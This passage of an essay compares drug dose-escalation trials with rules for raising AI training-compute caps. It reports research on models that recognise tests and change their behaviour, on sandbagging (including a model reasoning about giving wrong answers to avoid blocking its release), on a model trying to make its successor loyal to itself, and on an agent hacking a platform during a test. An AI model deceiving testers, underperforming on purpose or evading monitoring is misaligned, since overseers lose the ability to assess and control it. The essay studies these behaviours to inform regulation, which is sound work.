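| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
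| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that fails nine times out of ten will usually reach the threshold. Anthropic wanted this because it expected that someone could easily improve such a model, and it set the threshold at half the tasks as a safety buffer. The wording matters as much here as in the bowel cancer trial. If a pass had required five successes in ten tries, a model with a 20 percent success rate would have passed a given task only 3 percent of the time, instead of 89 percent.

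Capabilities have advantages as an endpoint. Testers can look for them before release or partway through training, and can repeat a test if they doubt the result. They can also separate ability from willingness. Anthropic planned to test versions of its models that it had trained to be as helpful as possible, so that testers wouldn't mistake a refusal for an inability. It reasoned that a thief could probably remove a model's safety training for less than 1 percent of the cost of training the model.

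But a model can reach a capability threshold without malfunctioning. One of Anthropic's five tasks was to add a feature to a common web-programming tool, which is the kind of work customers pay for. If larger models keep improving, they will eventually reach any fixed threshold. Reaching it means that safeguards need to be stronger, and under the 2023 policy Anthropic would have paused training only until they were.

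Supportive care in cancer trials plays the same role as those safeguards. Bellio and colleagues routinely gave patients pegfilgrastim, a drug that helps the body make white blood cells, and they think this probably explains why few patients had a shortage of them. With good supportive care, patients may tolerate a higher dose of the drug being tested. The largest safe training run likewise depends on both the model and the safeguards available, so a regulator setting the cap would have to say which safeguards it assumed.

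### Misaligned behaviour

Deceiving testers or trying to escape monitoring is much closer to a true DLT. If the feared catastrophe is an AI system taking control from people, a model's failed attempt to get around them is a small version of the same harm. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a model caught trying to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to humans. It says that slowing development would probably help, but that the company should above all stop using that model until good protections are in place.

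The number of dose-limiting toxicities that testers find may fall as models become more dangerous. Dose escalation assumes that harm becomes more frequent at higher doses, and a drug has no way to conceal its side effects. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a more advanced misaligned model might know enough about its situation to conceal what it could do in some tests. Suppose that 10 percent of models at one size are misaligned and testers catch 80 percent of them, but at the next size 30 percent are misaligned and testers catch 20 percent of them. The testers would find a problem in 8 percent of the smaller models and 6 percent of the larger ones, and an escalation rule would treat the larger size as safer.

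Developers could produce the same pattern without meaning to. If a failed test delays their next training run, they have a strong reason to train away whatever behaviour the test detects, and the model may learn only to avoid detection. So a regulator should treat any misaligned behaviour as grounds for stopping, but should not raise the compute cap just because none has appeared.

### Incidents in use

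Incidents are the most natural thing to count, because they involve actual harm and vary in severity. A scale like the one for drug reactions could grade them from a nuisance to a costly fraud to an attack that kills people. A rising number of small incidents would be a useful warning of dangers that grow gradually, such as fraud or ordinary hacking, but it might give no warning of a biological attack or a takeover, which could happen without smaller incidents first.

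Most incidents also happen only after people have begun to use the model, when the regulator may already have allowed a larger one. The number of incidents depends on much besides training compute. If ten times as many people use the same model, incidents may rise tenfold. A regulator would need to count them per user or per task, just as a trial reports DLTs per patient.

Finding the cause is harder still. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Futures Project cites the hack as the kind of incident companies should report to outside assessors. The harm was real but survivable, so the hack looks a lot like a DLT. But it happened during a test, and the cause could be the model, the design of the test or the security around it. Only a problem with the model would clearly be a reason against a larger training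 run. The National Cancer Institute's definition of an adverse event suggests that it would be sensible to record every incident first and argue about the cause afterwards.

A regulator could define a blocking result the way a trial defines a DLT, by severity, cause and timing. For example, a model might block the next compute increase if it passes at least half of a fixed set of tasks, each within ten tries, at any time between the first test during training and six months after release. One confirmed attempt to deceive testers or escape monitoring would also count, as would withdrawing a model before the tests were complete. Incidents would count if an independent panel judged that the model had possibly caused them. Nobody has proposed this particular rule, and its numbers are placeholders.

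### Thresholds for capability and for risk

That rule would still leave the accepted level of risk unstated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways of deciding when an AI system is too dangerous. A *capability threshold* names an ability that triggers extra safety measures, as Anthropic's did. A *risk threshold* sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. An oncologist's target DLT rate is a kind of risk threshold, and it is easy to use because investigators can count the DLTs.

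Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle. Because the limit is fixed beforehand, a company can't decide after seeing a result that a higher risk was acceptable. The company can also direct its safety spending to wherever that spending reduces risk most, without committing to particular measures that may turn out to be wrong. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Setting the limit also means deciding how much harm a given benefit is worth, which Koessler and colleagues think is ultimately a matter for regulators.

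One proposal is to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first state the acceptable risk, then trace how an AI system could cause harm and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds. The company or regulator would rely on capability tests for day-to-day decisions because they are easier to carry out. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

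This seems the right compromise for a stepped cap, partly because a capability threshold implies an accepted risk whether or not anyone states it. Anthropic set its threshold at half the tasks rather than a tenth, and so accepted some chance that a model below it was dangerous, but it gave no figure for that chance. The 3+3 design has the same defect, and statisticians spent decades working out what toxicity rate it targeted in practice. Publishing a figure, even a bad one, gives critics a specific number to dispute.

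### One percent a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government might eventually require each leading AI company to keep the existential risk it poses below a set limit, and gave about 1 percent a month as an illustration. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk.

The figure rests on a chain of assumptions. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, and a transition that fast would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China, and three companies would share the risk. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 0.94 percent risk in each compounds to about 40 percent (1 − 0.9906^54 ≈ 0.4). The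 project rounds the 0.94 percent to 1 percent, and adds that the monthly limit would have to be higher in practice because the danger would probably be greater towards the end.

The sum's use of 18 months is doubtful because that is how long the transition would take without regulation, and the regulation is meant to slow it down. If the transition took a year longer, keeping the total risk the same would limit each company to about 0.6 percent a month.

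The project calls the figure enormously high and contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that limit in every hour, and the failure would be the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity rather than the loss of an aircraft. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators regard a plant as unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 risk of death a year, whereas 1 percent a month comes to 11 percent a year.

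The project derives the figure from what it thinks the United States could achieve alone, and doesn't claim that such a risk is acceptable in itself. If China also slowed down, a lower risk would be achievable, and the project says the United States could then tighten the limit. Oncologists accept a high DLT rate for a similar reason, because the alternative is untreated cancer, although cancer patients at least agree to take the risk. The argument depends on how bad the alternative is, so someone who doubted that full-speed development carried a 75 percent chance of takeover would have no reason to accept 40 percent.

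Enforcing the limit would also depend on estimates that hardly exist yet. The project notes that METR's risk assessment of AI companies, which it treats as a forerunner of the scheme, contains no numerical estimates. It warns that companies would probably press the assessors for low figures, and that a hostile government could use such a subjective measure to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is cruder but harder to abuse in either way.

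### From the highest dose to the best one

Li and colleagues reviewed papers on recent phase I cancer trials and found that 97.7 percent described a search for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). US regulators now doubt that this is the right goal. In 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Project Optimus to change how companies choose doses for cancer drugs. The agency issued draft guidance in January 2023 and final guidance in August 2024, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Dose Optimization for Oncology Therapies*.

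The final version, the FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), explains why the MTD once made sense. Chemotherapy's effects rise steeply with dose, and patients with no good alternative were willing to accept serious side effects. That reasoning is weaker for targeted drugs, which often work just as well at doses below the MTD and may be taken for months or years. A dose that seemed tolerable for one cycle can wear patients down until they stop treatment and lose its benefit, and in some cases the side effects may shorten their lives.

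Regulators were slow to act on this. Mark Ratain, a pharmacologist at the University of Chicago, told Precision Oncology News that the FDA had given oncology "a pass" because people needed the drugs quickly and wrongly believed that more was better.

The FDA now asks companies to look for an optimized dosage, one that gives the best balance of benefit and risk or achieves the desired effect with the least toxicity. It recommends randomly assigning patients to several doses and comparing how well each dose works and is tolerated. The trial needn't be large enough to prove that one dose is superior. The FDA also suggests hiding the dose from doctors and patients, because they may assume that a higher dose works better. It wants companies to do this before approval, since afterwards many people may already be taking a bad dose and a comparison is harder to complete.

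The rules described so far for raising a compute cap have the older aim. They are meant to find the largest training run that doesn't produce too many blocking results, and they give a regulator no reason to stop except danger. The FDA observes that when a trial finds no MTD, companies often take the highest dose they tried into the next phase. Similarly, a regulator whose tests never found a danger would keep raising the cap until developers ran out of money or chips.

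A gate modelled on Project Optimus would also require developers who wanted a higher cap to provide evidence that a larger run was worthwhile. They would give the same tasks to the new model and to smaller ones, and judges would compare the results without knowing which model had produced them. The cap would rise only if the improvement seemed to justify the added risk.

The comparison with targeted drugs is imperfect because their benefits level off, whereas those of larger AI models have no obvious ceiling. In that respect compute is more like chemotherapy. A smaller model may be good enough for many jobs, but the argument for a larger one is usually that it could do jobs no model can do yet, and a comparison on existing tasks would miss those. A regulator that decided how useful AI ought to be would also have far more power over the industry than one that only checked for danger, and many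 people who would accept safety checks would object to that additional power.

The larger training run is sometimes the better one. The AI Futures Project points out that under a limit on risk, companies would have a reason to agree on algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer. A developer might then use more compute to reach the same level of capability, for instance to keep a model's reasoning readable. A rule that favoured small runs would discourage this, so an optimizing regulator would have to compare models by their capability and danger, and treat compute as a means of control.

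Project Optimus also illustrates the risk of relying on substitute endpoints. Toxicity was a fair sign that chemotherapy was working, but oncologists kept using it to choose doses after targeted drugs had weakened the connection. A test that predicts danger in today's AI models could similarly become less reliable for later ones. A regulator could require developers to show that each test on the list still works whenever they change how they build their models.

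## What a clean result at one level shows

All the escalation rules described so far treat a clean result as permission to go higher. In a drug trial, a clean result means that a few patients took a dose and none had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). For compute, it would mean that testers examined the models trained under the current cap and found nothing that blocks an increase. A clean result is reassuring only if the tests could have revealed the danger, and it is more reassuring when there were more independent tests.

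### The arithmetic of seeing no harm

If each trial causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when p equals

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call this value the 95 percent upper bound, because a clean record would be surprising if the true rate were any higher.

| Trials without harm | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
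|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For about 30 or more trials, the bound is close to 3/n. The Canadian statistician Hanley described this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to use it before they conclude that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong. Wheeler and colleagues give a figure of 46 percent for six clean patients, which is higher than the table's figure because it is the top of a two-sided interval.

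Three clean patients therefore rule out only DLT rates above 63 percent. Oncologists can tolerate that uncertainty because they accept a rate of around 25 percent, patients survive most DLTs, and the next cohort will probably expose a mistake. They can also get a firmer answer, since 11 patients in a row without a DLT bring the upper bound below 25 percent. Bringing it below 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 clean results in a row. If one in 100 models trained under some cap would cause a catastrophe, three models would all turn out harmless 97 percent of the time, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about that risk from a clean cohort of three.

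Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent. Suppose a developer says it has halved that rate. If the old rate was 1 percent, a clean run on AdvBench shifts the odds in favour of the lower rate by a factor of 14. If the old rate was 0.1 percent, the factor is only 1.3. A regulator that started from even odds and thought releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one would need 915 clean prompts in the first case and 9,204 in the second. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

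When nothing has gone wrong, the estimated rate of harm also depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. One regulator might start by considering every rate equally likely, and another might start with strong evidence that the rate is about 1 in 10,000. After three clean models, the first would estimate the rate at 20 percent and the second would still estimate it at about 1 in 10,000. Using the upper bound as a precaution doesn't avoid the problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such caution can backfire when someone uses the bound in a later decision. If an old model has passed 1,000 tests and a new one has passed 100, for example, their upper bounds make the new model look ten times as dangerous, although neither has failed. Winkler and colleagues would rather people stated their prior beliefs openly. If regulators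 did this, others could at least see where they disagree.

### One model, many tests

Testers can run a model thousands of times. If the tests resemble real use, a thousand clean runs put the upper bound on the model's failure rate at 0.3 percent, which is useful evidence about whether to release it. But a decision to raise the cap concerns models that nobody has trained yet. For that decision, the thousand runs count as a single example because they share the same training and the same flaws, much as a thousand blood tests on one patient reveal little about how the next patient will react.

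Statisticians adjust for this kind of repetition with the *design effect*. If n results come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. Kaur uses the formula for prompts written from a shared template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts in a benchmark would be worth about 153. The same formula limits what testers can learn from one model about others of its size. If the correlation between runs is 0.1, then 10,000 runs are worth about ten independent results, and another 10,000 would add almost nothing, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula is only an approximation, and developers rarely publish what it requires. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found none that reported how far their test results depended on one another.

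Even published counts can be hard to interpret. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that this omits the rate that matters to users, which is the share of responses that are harmful.

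When a task takes several steps, the same clean record can support very different conclusions. To test whether an AI agent could, for example, set up its own computing infrastructure, testers often split the task into milestones and start the agent at each one from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has failed ten times at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts it could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress after a failure.

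The numbers differ so much because 40 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 9 percent at each milestone. Four successes in a row at that rate are very unlikely, but an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. Both figures also assume that the success rate stays within the tested limit whatever happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which some hidden condition, such as a leaked password, lets the agent pass every milestone in 5 percent of campaigns. Tests from fresh starts would show a 5 percent success rate at each of two milestones, which suggests that the agent will complete both in one campaign out of 400, when it would actually complete both in one out of 20.

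*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the related question of how likely a system is to fail in a way nobody has seen before. Its method lets developers fix problems as they find them, and counts a failure as new only if the existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it. It requires independent test inputs and a fixed pattern of use. A developer could perhaps meet both conditions for one model over a few months. A step up in compute changes the pattern of use, because a more capable model attracts new users and new tasks.

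### Training several models of the same size

If the model is the unit that matters, the natural remedy is to train more than one at each cap. There is good evidence that models trained alike can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. Networks of the same size differed only in the seed, which determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in training and a group that mostly couldn't.

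Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They reset its last layers 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format, and the rest scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With a model three times as large, every copy scored at least 25 percent. Answering in the right format is a simple ability, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same kind of chance variation in models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes.

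A clean result from a single model could be luck. If 20 percent of the models trained under some cap acquire a dangerous ability, there is an 80 percent chance that one model will lack it and a 51 percent chance that three models will all lack it. The regulator would need to test 14 models to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the ability at least once.

Training a cohort of models at one cap before allowing a run at the next would be very expensive. If each step raises the cap fourfold, a cohort of three would use three quarters of the compute of that next run, and a cohort of 14 would use three and a half times as much. Zhao and colleagues reset only the last layers of their language model because training many large models from scratch costs too much. A regulator could ask developers to do the same with a finished model, but the copies would share most of their starting weights, so they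 would be far from independent.

Models from different companies vary more, and the companies will train them anyway, but they learn from overlapping text by similar methods. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, three companies' models would provide only as much information as one and a half independent ones. Extra models are probably most useful for checking how much chance affects the results. If two models trained in the same way differed widely in some dangerous ability, the regulator would know not to rely on a clean result from either.

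### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a subject behaves the same way in the test as outside it. A patient who wants to stay in a trial may play down a headache, but can't hide a low white blood cell count. An AI model that recognises a test can change any of its answers, and recent models often recognise tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation probably came from a test suite. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each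 of three companies did better than its predecessors. Some of this may reflect writing style, since the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the judging models found real conversations.

These scores measure what models can do when someone asks them directly. It is harder to find out how often they notice a test unprompted and whether they then act on it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute questioned two versions of Claude after test conversations. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the conversations as evaluations, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the rate of spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0 percent to 2.3 percent. A tester who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was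 declining.

Testers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognizes a test, even when it doesn't say so. In all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell evaluation prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. This awareness can affect test results. *A Model Organism* cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. Outside testers usually lack access to the internals of the leading commercial models.

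*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much it could matter whether an AI can tell tests from real use. A company thinks its coding assistant has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned, the assistant inserts a security flaw in 1 percent of its tasks. It completes 1,000 tests without inserting one. If it behaves the same way in tests as in real use, the chance that it is misaligned drops to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can always tell a test from real use, the chance stays at 50 percent.

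The cases in between are easy to calculate. Suppose that a misaligned assistant never inserts a flaw when it recognises a test, but otherwise does so in 1 percent of tasks:

| Share of tests it recognises | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 47% |
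| All | 100% | 50% |

The tests are still quite informative when the assistant recognises half of them, because 500 unrecognised tests are plenty. They lose most of their value when it recognises somewhere between 90 and 99 percent. So testing is still worthwhile at the levels of evaluation awareness in *EvalDetectBench*, but testers should count only the tests a model probably took for real use. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it can't guarantee its future safeguards against misaligned models, because the technology may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

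### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may also *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 on a biology test whose documentation stated that a high score would prevent the model's release. The model first planned to give some wrong answers to stay below the 50 percent threshold. It then submitted the correct answers because it suspected that the real test was whether it would cheat.

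Testers find sandbagging hard to detect because they must compare a model's score with its true ability, which is often what they are trying to find out. In a test from *Propensities Please* (2026), a model gets 20 data-analysis questions and is told that it will lose its ability to plan an analysis, check results and run code if it answers more than ten correctly. It also has instructions to help as many users as possible and to underperform covertly if a high score would prevent that. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if a second AI model reads the full transcript, including the reasoning, and decides that the error was deliberate. This avoids treating honest mistakes as deception, but a model that kept its intention out of its written reasoning would look weak.

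Psychologists who assess patients suspected of faking memory loss ask them questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, and would score 30 or less out of 100 only about once in 25,000 attempts. A person who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. It didn't work, because the models tended to favour an answer in a particular position instead of avoiding the correct one. A more capable model could presumably avoid detection by choosing at random.

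Another approach is to check whether the testers can detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepares five models. Some do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contains a password, while others perform normally but have distracting behaviors, such as switching languages. A blue team has to work out which models are sandbagging and on which tests. A regulator could run the same exercise with its own testers before trusting a clean result, and publish how many of the sandbagging models they caught.

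### Bringing out the full ability

A model can also underperform in a test because the testers are not skilled at eliciting its capabilities. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a patient who receives the full dose has the full reaction regardless of the doctor's skill.

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It named chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which a model tries several times and testers keep the best attempt. Both were already routine. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much, and said it had begun to track such gaps. In the same review, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that the extra time had improved the elicitation. If a few more days can improve elicitation, a fixed testing deadline probably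 reduces the number of dangers that testers find.

Later evidence suggests that elicitation matters much more for some abilities than for others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected the scores of about 5,000 existing models on six benchmarks and tested some 2,000 more. They compared models fresh from pre-training with the best results that developers had achieved by refining models trained with the same compute. The unrefined models were close to the best results on a test of knowledge but far below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Developers also kept improving mathematics results at the same compute, so a score for mathematical ability could be accurate at the time of the test but too low a year later.

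Tests for evaluation awareness have the same weakness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, understated other models' awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC. Outside testers have particular difficulty. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one of them blames short testing windows and limited access on the need to stay on good terms with AI companies. Many models now do so well on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish them.

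Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a reference model that testers know has the dangerous ability. If they find the ability in the reference model nine times out of ten, and wrongly report it in a safe model one time in ten, then one clean campaign against a new model reduces the odds of danger by a factor of nine. This is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the earlier case where the harm rate was 0.1 percent. If the testers would report danger in 85 percent of safe models too, a clean campaign is much weaker evidence, even with the same success rate on the reference model. A campaign counts as one trial even if an expert sends 100 prompts during it, because each prompt builds on the last.

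Positive controls come closest to giving testers the assurance that doctors get from a measured dose. But the reference model may be easier to test than the new one. If only the new model recognises evaluations, the success rate will be too optimistic. Testers may also struggle to get a clean result at all. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

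### Predicting the next level from this one

A clean result at one dose justifies a higher dose only if it is evidence about the higher dose. Trial designs assume that risk rises steadily with dose, so if a dose harms nobody, a slightly larger one will probably harm few people. For AI, how well this inference works depends on what researchers try to predict.

They can predict training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, quite well. A common formula is

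L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers estimate the other constants from smaller models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a fourfold step could double both. If a and b were both 0.3, that would cut the removable part of the loss by 19 percent.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that such formulas hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after careful tuning. When they tried four combinations of training settings at each model size, they saw no pattern. With 256, they could predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters from models with at most 34 million. They warn that small errors still compound when researchers extrapolate further.

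A regulator can't tell from lower loss which abilities a model will gain. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, it rose and then fell, got worse with scale, jumped suddenly or followed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. Performance on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and went up and down in another. These were ordinary benchmarks and fairly small models, and nobody has shown that dangerous abilities are equally erratic, but a regulator can't assume that they will be predictable.

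The random variation that Zhao and colleagues found makes compute look more like a drug in one respect. A patient either has a DLT or doesn't, but the probability of having one rises smoothly with the dose. Similarly, in their experiments, single models seemed to jump from failure to success, while the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A regulator could in principle estimate that share, as investigators estimate a DLT rate. But no network succeeded below a certain minimum size, and a regulator can't tell from clean results below that size where it lies. On a counting task, average performance fell over some ranges of size because fewer networks succeeded.

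Zhang and colleagues got better forecasts by predicting the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of compute, instead of the score of a typical model. They estimated the score that 98 percent of models fall below, then checked whether 98 percent of the next period's models fell below it too. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98 percent. This is encouraging, since a regulator cares most about the most capable model that someone could build under a cap. However, they checked their forecasts only at amounts of compute that their earlier data already covered. They showed that the relationship between compute and ability stays fairly stable over time, but not that it continues above the largest model so far, as it would need to for forecasters to write a skeleton for the next cap.

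### The case for small steps

A regulator that took small steps might not need long-range forecasts. Each test would only need to work for models slightly larger than those testers already knew, and they could redesign it before the next increase. In April 2023, Greg Brockman of OpenAI similarly suggested that developers could release successive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), so that people would meet a series of slightly better AIs instead of occasional large upgrades (quoted in Willison, 2023). Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, wanted testing to become more frequent. *Protecting against sudden capability jumps during training* proposes that the first tests in a run should give the model very little room to act, and later tests gradually more, so that developers notice a sudden jump in capability before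 the model can exploit it.

The argument holds for abilities that grow gradually and show up in part before they are complete. An agent that reaches one of four milestones under one cap and two under the next gives a useful warning. The argument is weaker for all-or-nothing abilities. In the addition experiments, networks split into good and bad performers as soon as they exceeded the minimum size, so a small increase in compute could still produce a large jump in what one model could do. A step must also be small in every way that affects ability. Raising the cap fourfold while introducing a new training method can be a much bigger change than raising the cap alone, even before counting the efficiency gains that accumulate between steps.

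With smaller steps, testers also have more chances to miss something. If they have a 1 percent chance of missing a dangerous jump at every step, the total risk over a hundredfold increase in compute is about 4 percent with four fourfold steps and 16 percent with 17 steps that each add a third. Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if they cut the chance of a miss per step to less than a quarter of what it is with fourfold steps. They may well do so for abilities that grow gradually, because testers would be comparing models that are nearly alike.

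Redesigning the tests at every step is also in tension with fixing the rule in advance. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed its risk thresholds. A regulator could keep the list of dangerous abilities and the rule for raising the cap fixed, but let testers change the tests as long as they publish their success rate on reference models before anyone trains a model at the new size.

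Those rates would also show a decline too slow to be obvious at any single step. Suppose testers catch 90 percent of deceptive models at the first cap, and their catch rate falls by a twentieth at each later step because models get slightly better at recognising tests. After 17 steps they would catch only 38 percent, and the results would look cleaner than ever. To notice this, the regulator would have to hide new deceptive models among those under test at every level, since the old ones would stay as easy to catch.

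## When to stop and who decides

When a test finds a danger, someone has to decide what to stop. Investigators in a drug trial have four options. They can stop raising the dose but keep treating new patients, move to a lower dose, suspend all dosing until someone has reviewed the evidence, or end the study. People who write about AI mostly speak of a "pause", which could mean any of these.

### Rules for stopping

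| Decision | Who still gets the drug | A formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop escalating | New patients, at the current dose or below | Two DLTs at one dose (3+3), or the same dose recommended for several cohorts running |
| Step down | New patients, at a lower dose | DLT rate above the upper BOIN boundary, or chance of overdose above a limit |
| Suspend dosing | Nobody, until a review is complete | One serious reaction, or two severe ones in the same cohort |
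| End the study | Nobody | High probability that even the lowest dose is too toxic |

Investigators sometimes stop a trial early because treating more patients seems unlikely to change which dose they choose. Chapple, Wojcik and McDaniel (2019), in *A regression based phase I clinical trial for late-onset toxicities*, simulated a design that stops once three cohorts in a row have had the same dose and the next cohort would get it too. Across ten scenarios, this rule cut the average trial from 24 patients to about 21 and lowered the average chance of finding the right dose from 57 to 55 percent.

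The table's rule for suspending dosing comes from European guidance on trials in healthy volunteers. Because these volunteers gain nothing from the drug, a single serious reaction is enough to suspend dosing and investigate, without estimating how often such reactions occur.

Ending a study is a bigger decision, since it may mean abandoning the drug. Many Bayesian designs end the trial if

P(p₁ > target | results so far) > c,

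where p₁ is the true DLT rate at the lowest dose and c is a limit such as 95 percent. Suppose the target is 30 percent and the statistician starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. The chance that the lowest dose is too toxic is then:

| DLTs at the lowest dose | Chance that its DLT rate exceeds 30% |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 92% |
| 3 of 3 | 99% |
| 3 of 6 | 87% |
| 4 of 6 | 97% |
| 4 of 9 | 85% |
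| 5 of 9 | 95.3% |

With a 95 percent limit, the trial ends after three DLTs in three patients, four in six or five in nine. This rule is lenient. If the lowest dose harmed half of all patients and was given to nine patients in cohorts of three, the rule would end the trial only 54 percent of the time. The 3+3 design would stop at that dose 83 percent of the time, after at most six patients. Leniency makes some sense when stopping would deprive patients of a possibly useful drug, but a regulator who applied the formula to AI would want a much lower limit.

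Some designs have no rule for concluding that every dose is too high, so they will sometimes recommend a harmful one. In simulations by Chapple and colleagues, the 3+3 design selects the lowest dose as the maximum tolerated dose even if two or three patients at that dose had dose-limiting toxicities. This probably explains why its strongest performance relative to the other designs came in a scenario where the lowest dose was the right one.

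### Harm that arrives late

All these rules miss harm that appears after the observation period, which is usually the first cycle of treatment. Investigators could watch each cohort for six months before treating the next, but the trial would then take years, and patients would have to wait for a place in it.

The *time-to-event CRM*, which Cheung and Chappell introduced in 2000, lets a trial use data from patients who are still under observation. If the observation window is τ and a patient has gone a time t without a DLT, that patient's weight is w = t/τ. In the ordinary CRM, a patient without a DLT contributes a factor of 1 − p to the probability of the results, where p is the DLT rate at the dose. In the time-to-event version, the factor is 1 − wp. The weight rises from zero when the patient starts to one at the end of the window. A patient who has a DLT counts in full straight away.

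Take the five-dose example from the section on the CRM, with a target of 25 percent and the same three values of b. Three patients have completed a six-month window at dose 2 without a DLT. Three more have started dose 3, and none has had a DLT yet. The next dose depends on how long they have been taking it:

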